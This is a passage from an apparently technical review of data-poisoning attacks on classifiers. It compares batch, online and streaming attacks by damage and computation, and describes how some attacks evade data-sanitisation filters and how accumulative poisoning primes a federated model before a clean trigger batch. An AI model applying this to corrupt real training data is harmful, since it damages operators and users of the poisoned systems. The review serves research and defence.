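The attacks may not be close to the best possible, even though their results are similar. Three of the four take their target models from the same label-flipping method, so they may share its weaknesses. On Enron, several attacks became weaker at higher budgets, which an optimal attack shouldn't do.

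Suya and colleagues also calculated an approximate upper limit on the error that any attack with a 3% budget could cause on an SVM. The limit was 20.1% for MNIST 1–7, where the best attack reached 3.6%, and 34.9% for Dogfish, where the best attack reached 8.7%. They suspect that the true limits are considerably lower, but there may still be room for a better attack of either kind.

The benchmark also covers a narrow range of conditions. Its seven datasets come from four sources, and all seven have two classes. Its budget is much smaller than many of those in the earlier comparison with the KKT attack, where 6,192 points on MNIST 1–7 amounted to 48% of the clean set. Differences between attacks may appear only at such high budgets.

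### Attacks on filtered data

Many operators remove unusual examples before training, which is called data sanitisation. Koh and colleagues tested their attacks against five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class:

- One filter measures how far an example lies from the centre of its class.
- The slab filter measures the same distance, but only along the line between the two class centres.
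- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the examples that it fits worst.
- Another filter looks for examples that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes examples with no others close by.

Each attack was run against every filter separately, and only the lowest resulting error was counted. With a 3% budget, the min-max attack still raised the error from 3% to 23.7% on Enron and from 12% to 29.2% on IMDB. The KKT attack raised it to 22.5% on Enron and 27.8% on IMDB.

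Both attacks tend to place many poisoning points close together, so each one has others as neighbours and appears normal under the nearest-neighbour filter. This is easiest for the KKT attack because it uses only two distinct points, apart from random rounding.

The loss filter was a bigger problem for the original min-max attack, which selects the high-loss examples that the filter removes. It reached an error of only 10.0% on Enron. Koh and colleagues solved this by allowing only examples with a low loss under the target model. If the attack works, the operator's model will be similar to the target and will also have a low loss on these examples. The KKT attack uses a similar constraint, so a target model helps the attacker evade this filter whether they choose points jointly or in sequence.

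Suya and colleagues didn't consider defences in their comparison with the KKT attack, so we can't tell how many of either attack's points a filter would have removed. They expect that a defence could restrict the search for the largest loss difference and force the attacker to add more points.

In the 2023 study, Suya and colleagues combined the class-centre and slab filters and measured how much the best attack still increased error. The increase fell from 31.9 to 25.6 percentage points on Enron, from 8.7 to 4.3 on Dogfish, and from 7.7 to 1.0 on MNIST 1–7 with a 10% budget. Filtering can therefore matter more than the choice of attack on some datasets, although most of the added error remains on Enron.

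### A heuristic that avoids the bilevel problem

In *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), Cinà, Vascon and colleagues ask whether attackers need bilevel optimisation to poison a linear classifier. Their attack crafts points that look like typical examples of one class and labels them as the other. Each point is a mix of a few existing training examples, so the attacker optimises only a few mixing weights instead of every feature. The paper reports that this does about as much damage as bilevel attacks, or more, with far less computation.

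This attack doesn't use the current model to choose the next point, so it isn't an online attack, and its speed can't come from choosing points in sequence. The KKT attack took 27 seconds, while a sequential bilevel attack took three days. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that attackers save computation mainly by avoiding the bilevel problem. They don't completely isolate that cause, because mixing existing examples also reduces the number of variables.

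### What the attacker knows

All of these experiments give the attacker knowledge that a real one might lack. Koh and colleagues, for example, let the attacker see the test data. In the 2023 study, Suya and colleagues found that this can make an attack look much stronger than it is. With a 3% budget on Dogfish, the poisoned model misclassified 31.8% of the test examples but only 6.5% of the clean training examples. The attack had exploited peculiarities of the 600 test images, so the model would probably misclassify a smaller share of new images.

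Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about how the operator trains the model. When the operator used a tenth of the regularisation that the attacker expected, the influence attack caused less than 10% error on Enron against the class-centre filter, while the min-max attack still caused 22%.

The experiments also included an operator who trained with a single pass over the data, and one who used logistic loss instead of hinge loss. All three attacks still worked against most filters, but the loss filter now removed much of the damage. The min-max attack was generally the most robust, but only one sequential attack was tested, so we can't say whether the sequence contributed to its robustness.

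### The cost of finding a target

Most published comparisons start with a target model and leave out the work of finding it. For Enron, Koh and colleagues generated 99 candidate targets and kept 48. In the 2023 benchmark, Suya and colleagues generated targets with error rates from 5% to 70%, ran the attacks on them, and reported the best result. An online attacker who tries several targets doesn't have to rerun the attack for every budget, but still has to run it once per target. With ten targets and 5,000 points each, the attacker would have to retrain the model 50,000 times.

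The choice of target can also distort a comparison, because a better target can more than halve the number of points an attack needs. When Suya and colleagues compared complete attacks, including the choice of target, they generated targets with their improved method for their own attack but with the original method for the KKT attack. Their attack reached the desired error much faster, but part of that lead must come from the better target.

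An online attacker sees the model's accuracy after every point and could try to save time by dropping targets that look unpromising early on, but early results can be misleading. In the run for 15% error on MNIST 1–7, most of the damage to the SVM came in the second half.

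## Timing experiments on neural networks

An attacker can retrain a simulated victim thousands of times on a laptop if it is a linear classifier. Retraining a neural network even once can take minutes or hours, and an online attack does this for every point. In 2022, Lu and colleagues used the running times of a new joint attack and three sequential ones to argue against sequential attacks.

### Producing all the points with a generator

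In the new attack, called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), the attacker doesn't adjust the poisoned images directly. Instead, the attacker trains a second neural network, the generator, which takes ordinary training images with their labels and returns altered images. The labels stay the same. The attack works like this:

1. Train the victim network on clean data, and train the generator to reproduce the images it receives.
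2. Pass some of the training images through the generator to get the poisoning points.
3. Update the generator once, in the direction that raises the victim's validation loss.
4. Update the victim with 20 steps of gradient descent on the clean and poisoned data.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after 200 epochs.

To measure the damage, Lu and colleagues then train a new victim from scratch on the clean data and the final poisoning points.

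Step 3 uses the implicit gradient. If φ stands for the generator's parameters and M_j is the matrix M for the jth poisoning point, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\varphi}L(D_v,\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial\tilde x_j}{\partial\varphi}\right)^{\!\top}M_j^{\top}v,\qquad v=H^{-1}g$$

As in the influence attack, all the points share the same v. A larger budget adds terms to the sum and images to the victim's training data, but no linear systems or parameters. Lu and colleagues therefore say the running time doesn't grow with the budget. This is nearly true for small budgets, since going from 1% to 3% of 42,000 training images adds only 840 images. The generator's main benefit is that the attacker doesn't have to optimise separate pixel values for thousands of images.

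The gradient is approximate, partly because the victim is not fully trained. Liao and colleagues add that iterative solvers such as conjugate gradient are guaranteed to converge only if the training objective doesn't curve downwards in any direction.

The attacker still has to keep retraining the victim model. When Lu and colleagues skipped this retraining (step 4), the attack lowered the accuracy of a three-layer network by only 0.02 percentage points. The drop was 1.01 points with one victim update per round and 1.50 points with 20.

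### Running times on MNIST

Lu and colleagues compared TGDA with the min-max attack, the improved min-max attack of Koh and colleagues, and the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues. The attacked models were logistic regression, a three-layer network and a small convolutional network, a type designed for images. All three classified the ten MNIST digits, and the poisoning budget was 3%.

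Each cell shows the running time in hours, then the drop in accuracy in percentage points. A negative drop means the victim became more accurate.

| Attack | How it chooses points | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | No optimisation | 0 h; 1.52 | 0 h; 0.05 | 0 h; 0.01 |
| Min-max | One after another | 0.7 h; 2.55 | 13 h; −0.03 | 63 h; −0.42 |
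| Improved min-max | One after another | 19 h; 2.79 | 73 h; 0.22 | 246 h; 0.06 |
| Back-gradient | One after another | 27 h; 2.53 | 239 h; 0.37 | 2,153 h; 0.09 |
| TGDA | Jointly | 1.1 h; 2.79 | 15 h; 1.50 | 75 h; 1.11 |

The back-gradient attack took about 90 days on the convolutional network. Its budget was 3% of 42,000 images, or 1,260 points, so each point took roughly 1.7 hours.

Lu and colleagues write that TGDA is at least ten times faster than earlier attacks. On both neural networks, the back-gradient attack did take at least ten times as long as TGDA, but the improved min-max attack took only three to five times as long. The original min-max attack, which also chooses its points in sequence, was the fastest optimised attack on all three models.

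The min-max attack did no damage to the networks, though, so its speed is useless to an attacker. A fair comparison measures how long each attack takes to do the same damage. On logistic regression, TGDA and the improved min-max attack both lowered accuracy by 2.79 points, and TGDA was about 17 times faster. But the original min-max attack did about 90% as much damage as TGDA in less than two-thirds of TGDA's time, so a sequential attack can be competitive on this convex model.

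None of the sequential attacks on the networks did nearly as much damage as TGDA, so we can't calculate how much faster TGDA is for equal damage. The best sequential attack on the three-layer network, the back-gradient attack, took 16 times as long as TGDA and did a quarter of the damage.

Crafting poisoned points against a simple model is faster, but the points didn't work well on a more complicated one. The points Lu and colleagues crafted against logistic regression in about an hour lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. Points crafted against the convolutional network worked on all three models but took 75 hours.

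### What the hours include

The timings depend on the programs as well as the algorithms. Lu and colleagues ran existing code for the three sequential attacks because they couldn't fit those attacks into their own generator framework. The two min-max attacks also needed changes before they could run on neural networks. Some of the difference in speed may therefore come from how well each program uses a graphics card.

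The hours also exclude the training in step 1. Lu and colleagues say this training takes the same time for every method, but only TGDA has a generator to train. The attack depends on this training, since without it the drop on the convolutional network shrank from 1.11 to 0.41 points. Training a small generator to copy images probably takes far less than 75 hours, so including it is unlikely to change the ranking much.

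TGDA can also do more damage if the attacker runs it for longer. Using 20 generator updates for every victim update increased the drop on the three-layer network from 1.50 to 1.71 points, but took ten times as much computation.

### Why the min-max attacks fail on networks

The results don't show that the min-max attacks failed because they choose points in sequence. Their objective and their target models are more likely causes.

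The original min-max objective also counts the loss on the poisoned images. A neural network can handle these separately and still classify clean images correctly. Lu and colleagues also tried this objective in TGDA, where the generator produces all the points jointly, and it again damaged neither network. The drops they report, −0.03 and −0.42 points, are identical to those for the sequential min-max attack, so it isn't clear that these were separate runs.

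On logistic regression, the joint version lowered accuracy by 0.02 points and the sequential version by 2.55. This may be because the min-max attack can choose each point's label, while the generator has to keep the original labels.

The improved min-max attack relies on a target model produced by label flipping, which barely lowers these networks' accuracy. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on the three-layer network and 0.07 on the convolutional one. An attacker therefore gains little by reaching such a target model.

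Only the back-gradient attack uses the validation loss as its objective and needs no target model. It is slow because the attacker computes bilevel gradients for one point at a time.

The timings by Lu and colleagues are strong evidence against crafting points one by one with bilevel gradients. But Lu and colleagues didn't test Suya and colleagues' online attack, the sequential method with the best results on linear classifiers, because they consider it suitable only for convex models.

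### How small datasets hide the cost

Muñoz-González and colleagues reported that the back-gradient attack works on neural networks, but they used only 1,000 MNIST training images. Lu and colleagues object that using such small subsets can make it hard to see how long a sequential attack would take on the full data.

A 3% budget allows 30 poisoning points for 1,000 training images and 1,260 for 42,000. The attacker must craft 42 times as many points for the larger set, and each takes about 42 times as long if retraining time is proportional to the amount of data. The total time therefore grows by a factor of about 42², or 1,764. For a joint attack with a fixed number of epochs, it grows only by a factor of about 42.

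Using these factors to scale down the times for the convolutional network gives a rough idea of how the comparison would look on the small subset:

| Attack | 42,000 images (measured) | 1,000 images (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient | 2,153 hours | 1.2 hours |
| TGDA | 75 hours | 1.8 hours |

On 1,000 images, the sequential attack might be slightly faster. This estimate is rough because it ignores fixed overheads, but it shows how two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same two attacks.

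Small subsets can also make an attack look more harmful. Lu and colleagues tested the back-gradient attack and an older SVM attack on MNIST 1–7, varying the size of the training set but keeping the budget at 3%. Both attacks did less damage as the training set grew.

### CIFAR-10 and MetaPoison

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Lu and colleagues considered the back-gradient attack too slow to run on it, so they compared TGDA with MetaPoison. In their set-up, MetaPoison computes only two training steps ahead and averages the results over 24 simulated networks. The budget was again 3%, and one of the victim models was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network.

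| Victim | Clean accuracy | MetaPoison | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 69.44% | 35 h; 1.13 | 42 h; 4.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 108 h; 2.05 | 162 h; 5.54 |

TGDA took 20% longer than MetaPoison on the first network and 50% longer on the second, and did about three to four times as much damage. Lu and colleagues ran TGDA on eight graphics cards, splitting the data equally among them. If all eight were busy throughout, the attack on ResNet-18 used almost 1,300 card-hours. They don't state how many cards MetaPoison used, so the difference in computation could be much larger than the difference in hours.

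MetaPoison was also at a disadvantage because it was designed to get one particular image misclassified, not to lower overall accuracy. Both attacks optimise their points jointly, so the comparison is between two ways of approximating the bilevel gradient and provides no evidence about whether to choose points in sequence.

The running time of TGDA hardly depends on the budget, so an attacker who can place more points might use a larger budget, but the gain is modest. With as many poisoning points as clean examples, which is 33 times the original budget, the accuracy drop on ResNet-18 rose from 5.54 to 17.21 points. Lu and colleagues concede that poisoning deep networks or larger datasets such as ImageNet still takes a lot of computation, even with their attack.

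### Gradient Canceling on neural networks

In their 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues did much more damage with Gradient Canceling, the joint attack that fixes a target model and doesn't differentiate through training. The attacker first computes r, the gradient that remains at the target θ_p after adding up the clean and poisoned data:

$$r=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_p;x,y)+\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_p;\tilde x,\tilde y)\Big]$$

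The attacker then tries to make r zero by minimising ½‖r‖². The gradient of this with respect to the jth poisoning point is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,M_j^{\top}r$$

This has nearly the same form as the implicit gradient, with r in place of −H⁻¹g. The attacker computes r from ordinary gradients, without solving a linear system.

The table shows how much accuracy drops with a 3% budget. It also includes gradient matching, in which the attacker imitates a harmful gradient at the clean model. ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18, and TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images.

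| Dataset and victim | TGDA | Gradient matching | Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.79 | 3.33 | 22.97 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 1.50 | 2.82 | 6.10 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.11 | 2.01 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 6.01 | 13.73 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.42 | 5.53 | 13.22 |

Lu and colleagues don't give running times in hours for Gradient Canceling. Its steps take little computation, so the attack is very probably faster than TGDA, but we can't say by how much. To choose a target, they generate a range of candidates, run the attack on those that seem reachable, and keep the one that does the most damage on validation data.

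Much of the extra damage seems to come from better targets. Lu and colleagues tested Gradient Canceling using target models that TGDA had produced with a 100% budget. With a 3% budget, Gradient Canceling then lowered accuracy by 1.39 points on the three-layer network and 0.98 points on the convolutional one, slightly less than TGDA did with the same budget.

The main results also depend on poisoned images with pixel values outside the range of the clean images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the drop on the convolutional network shrank from 9.55 to 5.87 points, still about five times the drop from TGDA.

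An offline attacker can get some idea of the necessary budget without training anything. With logistic loss, a poisoning point can cancel at most about 0.28 of the clean gradient's component along θ_p. This is the highest value of t/(1 + eᵗ), where t is the target model's score for the point. If g_c is the average clean gradient at the target, the budget as a share of the clean set must therefore be at least

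$$\tau\approx\max\{\,3.6\;\theta_p^{\top}g_c,\ 0\,\}$$

Lu and colleagues use the same formula as a rough guide for networks. The online attacker's freedom to stop at any time is still useful, because an attack can do harm long before it reaches its target. For the convolutional network, the threshold was 98% of the clean set, but a 3% budget already lowered accuracy by 9.55 points. An attacker who wants the smallest budget for a given amount of damage would still have to try several budgets.

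### Newer joint attacks

More recent work has improved joint attacks further. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) returns to differentiating through the whole training process, after altering the training algorithm so that small changes to the data have smoother effects. On CIFAR-10, its attack corrupted 1,000 of the 40,000 training images and lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. In the same test, Gradient Canceling lowered it by less than one point.

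This is surprising because Lu and colleagues measured a drop of 13.73 points on the same dataset with a similar budget. A plausible reason for the difference is that the victim in the 2025 study trained for only 12 epochs. Gradient Canceling is designed to make the gradient vanish at the target, and a short training run may end far from the target. The 2025 attack also changes existing images instead of adding new ones, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because Lu and colleagues found that replacing images made Gradient Canceling slightly stronger.

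Joint attacks have also become faster. With the Hessian approximation that Liao and colleagues tested in 2026, an offline attacker can take less time than TGDA did in the 2022 comparison.

### The online attack on a small network

In an appendix, Suya and colleagues tested their own attack on a three-layer network using MNIST 1–7 data. The attacker wanted the network to classify ones as sevens.

The guarantee from the paper's first theorem doesn't apply here, because training may not find the model with the lowest total loss. Even if that model is the target, the operator may get a different one, depending on the initial weights and the order of the data. The search for the largest loss difference isn't convex either, so the attacker may not find the most useful example.

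These problems appeared in practice, where simple label flipping with the same budget produced very different error rates from one run to the next. Suya and colleagues therefore trained on all the data at once instead of in small batches, and used the same initial weights for the target and for every retraining. This makes the results more stable, but it also prevents the attacker from saving time by starting each retraining from the previous model.

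Even then, the attack failed. The largest loss difference fell sharply in the first few rounds and seemed to converge, but accuracy on the ones dropped by less than two percentage points, even with a budget of 55%. Suya and colleagues don't know why, but suspect a mismatch between the loss function and the attacker's goal. If the largest loss difference had been close to zero, the network would also have misclassified the ones, as the target does. So either the difference levelled off well above zero, or the search missed examples on which it was still large.

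The attack worked once Suya and colleagues restricted the search to a fixed list of mislabelled images. They set aside half of the dataset for this list. In each round, the attacker picked the listed image with the largest loss difference, which requires no gradients with respect to the pixels. When the attacker knew the victim's initial weights, the attack was much more effective than random label flipping. Adding up to ten copies of each image per round gave similar results and cut the running time by nearly 90%.

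When the attacker didn't know the initial weights, the attack was weaker and its results varied widely across ten initialisations, but it still did better than label flipping. Suya and colleagues didn't compare it with an offline attack that optimises its points, and they give no running times in hours, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of attack takes less computation on a network. They also tried convolutional networks, where the loss converged smoothly but the accuracy fluctuated erratically, and left that problem for future work.

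## Theory and experiments on models that learn from a stream

An attacker only has to simulate one small adjustment to find out what the next message will do to a spam filter that learns from a stream. It takes more work to calculate how that message will affect all later versions of the filter, or to plan for messages that haven't arrived yet.

### The effect of the next point

The most common kind of online learner takes one step of gradient descent per example. If the next example is a poisoning point with features x̃ and label ỹ, the parameters change from θ_t to

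$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_t;\tilde x,\tilde y)$$

This formula replaces the inner optimisation in the bilevel problem. The attacker now has a single-level problem, which is to find the x̃ that maximises the validation loss at θ_{t+1}. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, build an attack on this simplification. Since x̃ appears only in the last term, the chain rule gives

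$$\nabla_{\tilde x}L(D_v,\theta_{t+1})=-\eta\,M_t^{\top}g_{t+1}$$

M_t is the same matrix of mixed derivatives as before, evaluated at θ_t, and g_{t+1} is the gradient of the validation loss at the new parameters. For a batch learner, the corresponding gradient was −(1/N) MᵀH⁻¹g. The online gradient has no inverse Hessian, and it has the learning rate η in place of 1/N. The attacker has to recompute θ_{t+1} whenever they change x̃, but this takes one gradient step instead of a full retraining.

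The number of points an attacker needs also changes when a model learns from a stream. In a model with one parameter θ and loss ½(θ − x)², each example x moves θ a fraction η of the way towards x. If the attacker raises one example by 1, θ immediately rises by η, however many examples came before. With η = 0.01, this is 100 times the effect of the same change when the model is fitted to 10,000 examples at once. But each later example multiplies the effect by 1 − η, so only about 1% of it remains after 460 clean examples. An attacker can therefore do temporary damage with few points, but has to keep adding points to maintain it.

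The one-step gradient also assumes that the attacker knows the exact state of the model when the point arrives. Collinge and colleagues expect a purely greedy attack to do poorly if genuine examples that the attacker can't foresee arrive between the poisoning points. Their attacker therefore crafts each point against a slightly different simulated model:

1. Train a model on the clean training data.
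2. Draw a random sample of clean examples and add the poisoning points crafted so far.
3. Starting from the model in step 1, train for one pass over this mixture.
4. Use the one-step gradient to craft the next point, and return to step 2.

The sample size depends on the share of poison the attacker expects in the stream. For 100 poison points and a 10% share, the attacker would draw 900 clean examples each time. Training in step 3 would then process about 95,000 examples in total, or less than two passes over a dataset of 50,000.

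Collinge and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model that learned to recognise MNIST digits from batches of 32. The attacker wanted it to confuse sixes and nines. With 10% poison, the error between these two digits rose from 12% to 25%. They don't compare this attack with one that optimises its points jointly, and they give no running times.

### Planning over a known stream

Collinge and colleagues cite Wang and Chaudhuri for the claim that attacks on online learners are single-level problems. Yet Wang and Chaudhuri themselves describe the gradient as harder to compute than in the offline case. The two statements are compatible. There is no inner optimisation, but if the attacker cares about the model after T examples, the effect of an early example passes through every later update:

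$$\nabla_{x_i}F(\theta_T)=-\eta_i M_i^{\top}(I-\eta_{i+1}H_{i+1})\cdots(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\,\nabla F(\theta_T)$$

F is the attacker's objective, and H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on example t. The calculation is the same as unrolling the training steps of a batch learner, except that each step uses its own example. The shortcuts from the KKT conditions don't apply, because they require a model that minimises the training loss, and an online learner generally doesn't minimise it.

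The gradients for neighbouring examples share nearly all their factors, so Wang and Chaudhuri start at the end of the stream and work backwards, adding one factor at a time. This gives all T gradients in one sweep. With d features, each matrix-vector product takes O(d²) time, so the sweep takes O(Td²). For a stream of 400 examples, computing every gradient separately would take about 200 times as long. For logistic regression, an attacker could reduce the time to O(Td), because H_t is a multiple of the identity matrix plus a multiple of x_t x_tᵀ, so multiplying it by a vector takes only an inner product and an addition.

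Wang and Chaudhuri study two attacker goals. In the semi-online setting, only the final model matters, as when a company trains a classifier on a stream and then deploys it unchanged. In the fully-online setting, the attacker wants to maximise the sum of F(θ_t) over all steps. This would suit an attack on a tool that predicts share prices while still learning.

The attacker also has to decide which examples to alter. There are roughly 2 × 10⁵⁵ ways to pick 40 examples out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri propose three ways to narrow the search:

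- In the incremental attack, the attacker computes the gradient for every example, alters the one with the largest gradient by a small step, and repeats this until K different examples have changed.
- In the interval attack, the attacker jointly optimises K consecutive examples, tries different starting positions, and keeps the best result.
- In the teach-and-reinforce attack, the attacker alters a block of examples at the start to teach the model something false, and then alters examples at regular intervals to keep it that way. With 40 changes split equally, this means the first 20 examples and then every 19th.

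The incremental attack takes a lot of computation because every small step requires another sweep over the stream, and it is prone to local optima. Wang and Chaudhuri describe the interval attack as faster but don't report running times. The teach-and-reinforce attack probably takes the least computation, since they try only four ways of splitting the budget, while the interval attack has up to 360 possible starting positions when it changes 40 of 400 examples.

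Only the incremental attack is greedy. It isn't an online attack in the sense used here, because the attacker can go back and change an earlier example again. In the two faster attacks, the attacker optimises many examples jointly.

The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including MNIST 1–7 and a spam dataset. The incremental and interval attacks generally did the most damage to the final model, and the teach-and-reinforce attack did the most over the whole stream. In both settings, the best of the three beat label flipping and an offline attack designed for batch-trained SVMs. Wang and Chaudhuri inserted the offline attack's points at random positions in the stream.

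An attacker therefore gains from knowing that the victim learns from a stream. But the comparison is not evidence that choosing points in sequence helps, because the offline attack, by Biggio and colleagues, crafts its points one at a time, while the interval attack optimises a whole block together.

The best positions to alter depended on how quickly the learning rate fell. Attacks on the final model mostly altered examples near the end of the stream when the rate was constant or fell slowly, and near the start when it fell quickly. The one-parameter model helps explain this, because with a learning rate of c/t, example i has a weight in the final model roughly proportional to i^(c−1). With c = 1, the model is the ordinary average and order doesn't matter, but with a smaller c the early examples count for more. In the MNIST experiments with a quickly falling rate, c was 0.25. All three attacks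 worked best against learners whose rate fell quickly, probably because the final model depends so heavily on a few early examples.

### Planning without knowing the future

An attacker can rarely see all of a stream like incoming email in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore study an attacker who can't see future examples and can alter only the one about to arrive. They treat the attack as an optimal control problem, the kind an engineer faces when steering a system through unpredictable disturbances.

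At step t, the attacker sees the model θ_t and the next clean example z_t, and replaces it with a_t. The cost of this step is

$$g_t=\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}+g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t)$$

The first term measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and the second measures how much the attacker changes the example. The constant λ balances the two. The attacker tries to minimise the expected sum of γᵗg_t, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1 and gives later steps less weight. The second term's penalty on each change replaces a fixed poisoning budget.

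Zhang and colleagues test two ways of planning. One is model predictive control, which engineers use widely in cars and chemical plants:

1. Estimate the distribution of the data from the examples seen so far, and draw h imaginary future examples from it.
2. Find the h changes that would minimise the total cost if these examples really arrived.
3. Make only the first change, wait for the next real example, and plan again.

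With h = 1, this reduces to the greedy attack. Alternatively, the attacker can use reinforcement learning to train a neural network on simulated streams before the attack. Given any model and incoming example, the network outputs a change, so the attacker doesn't need to plan again during the attack.

In a small experiment, the victim divided numbers into two clusters and adjusted the cluster centres after each example. The true centres were at −1 and 1, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and 3. After 500 examples, the total costs were as follows:

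| Attack | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Model predictive control | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The greedy attack achieved only 11% of the clairvoyant attack's saving, while both planning attacks achieved more than 99%. The greedy attack made small changes that never moved the centres far. The planning attacks made large changes at first, which raised their costs for a while, and then needed only small ones to keep the centres in place.

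The results were similar on ten real datasets, five with online logistic regression and five with online clustering. On all ten, the greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack. Model predictive control matched the clairvoyant attack on the seven datasets where the attacker planned 80 steps ahead. On the other three, computing time limited planning to 20 steps, and reinforcement learning did better than model predictive control.

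The time limit was 24 hours for 300 altered examples on a 12-core processor, or up to about five minutes per example. An attacker who prepares points for a batch learner can usually take that long, but an attacker on a stream has to finish before the next example arrives. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend model predictive control for medium-sized problems where the model updates about once a day, and reinforcement learning for large problems with frequent updates. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation, but the attacker can do most of it in advance.

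Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what the attacker loses by not knowing the true distribution of the data. If C_max is the highest possible cost of a single step and ε is the total difference between the estimated and true distributions, this loss, which they call regret, is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The limit shrinks as the attacker sees more data, but halving it takes about four times as many examples. It is very loose for the experiments. With γ = 0.99, it equals 9,900 C_max ε, although the total discounted cost of any attack can never exceed 100 C_max. The theorem is therefore uninformative unless ε is below about 0.01. For data with only 100 distinct examples, the formula guarantees such a small ε with 95% confidence only after about 1.4 million observations. In the clustering experiment, the planned attacks came within 1% of the clairvoyant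 cost after a few hundred observations. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the theorem that not knowing future data adds little to the attacker's cost.

### When a greedy attack is good enough

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about greedy attacks. In their analysis, a "teacher" model supplies the correct labels and a "student" model learns from them as they arrive in batches. The attacker can't touch the features but can shift each label y towards a false label y*:

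$$y^{\dagger}=(1-a)\,y+a\,y^*$$

The label is correct when a = 0 and completely false when a = 1. As in the work of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker's objective penalizes large changes and any remaining gap between the student and the target.

The greedy attacker plans only one training step ahead, but it can choose how much weight to give the student's error in that step. It sets this weight before the attack by simulating the long-run cost for different values. For linear models, Margiotta and colleagues find that a good weight is about the number of steps over which the student forgets a change, which was 50 in their experiments.

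With this calibration, the greedy and clairvoyant attacks produced almost identical students on the same stream of single examples. The greedy attacker generally made somewhat larger changes, so its average cost was slightly higher, though still the second lowest of the strategies tested. The clairvoyant attacker made a few very large changes at moments when they would help it later.

The calibration probably explains much of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. In the one-parameter model with their values, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the total benefit of a small push towards the target over all later steps is about 50 times its benefit in the next step alone. Their greedy attacker counts only the immediate benefit, so its changes are far too small. For logistic regression, the attacker's objective as Zhang and colleagues write it uses the model before the update, so a strictly greedy attacker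 would have no reason to change anything.

The studies also cover different time scales. Margiotta and colleagues measure costs after the student has settled into a steady state, while Zhang and colleagues include the first few hundred steps, when large changes are most useful. Margiotta and colleagues acknowledge they haven't analysed attacks with a time limit.

Their results also show that batch size matters. Let d be the student's distance from the teacher, with 0 for a student that predicts the correct labels and 1 for one that predicts the target's labels. For a linear student that learns in batches of P examples, the greedy attack leads to an average student at distance

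$$d=\frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C+1}$$

where C is the price of changing labels. With C = 1, the distance is 0.75 for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten, and close to 0.5 for very large batches. The attacker does better with small batches because one value of a applies to the whole batch, and with a single example the attacker can tailor it exactly. If the attacker can choose a separately for each example, the distance is 0.75 for any batch size.

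A small change in the penalty on label changes can greatly change the student's accuracy. If the target always gives the opposite label and the batches are very large, the student classifies everything correctly until d exceeds 0.5, and then gets everything wrong. If the attacker controls only a tenth of each large batch, d falls from 0.5 to about 0.09 at the same penalty. The penalty would have to be about ten times smaller to bring d back to 0.5.

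The close match with the clairvoyant attack comes from experiments on a linear model and a perceptron with ten artificial features. For a two-layer network, Margiotta and colleagues couldn't compute the clairvoyant attack because the optimisation problem was too difficult. They also ran greedy attacks on image classifiers, including ResNet-18, and saw the same sudden drop in accuracy, but they didn't compare strategies on these classifiers. None of the models they attacked had a defence, and calibration was slow for networks that updated all their parameters.

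### Preparing the model for a later batch

If the operator monitors accuracy and stops training when it drops, a greedy attacker who lowers it little by little may not get far. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that first makes the model fragile without lowering its accuracy much, then causes a sharp drop in one update.

Suppose a batch B arrives at step T. For a small learning rate, the validation loss after the update is approximately

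$$L(D_v,\theta_{T+1})\approx L(D_v,\theta_T)-\eta\,\nabla L(D_v,\theta_T)^{\top}\,\nabla L(B,\theta_T)$$

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so training on B lowers the validation loss. A greedy attacker changes B to make the gradients' product negative. Pang and colleagues also change the earlier batches, so that the model reaches a state θ_T in which training on B does as much harm as possible. For each preparatory batch, the attacker looks for a gradient that both improves the model on clean data and makes the later product more negative. The last batch, which they call the trigger batch, can then be completely clean.

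The most dramatic result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute updates from their own data and send them to a server. The attacker altered these updates instead of training examples. The model was a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps, and the server limited the size of each update. After 1,000 preparatory steps, its accuracy was still 82.09%, but one update on a clean batch then reduced it to 27.66%. A greedy attack on a single update reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

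The greedy attacker interfered with one update and the other attacker with 1,000, so their budgets differed. The limit on update size also matters a great deal. The table shows the accuracy in percent after the final update, both for the best greedy attack at each limit and for the preparation setting that produced the 27.66%.

| Limit on update size | Greedy | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 21.7 |
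| 10 | 70.2 | 27.7 |
| 1 | 83.1 | 69.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.7 | 81.0 |

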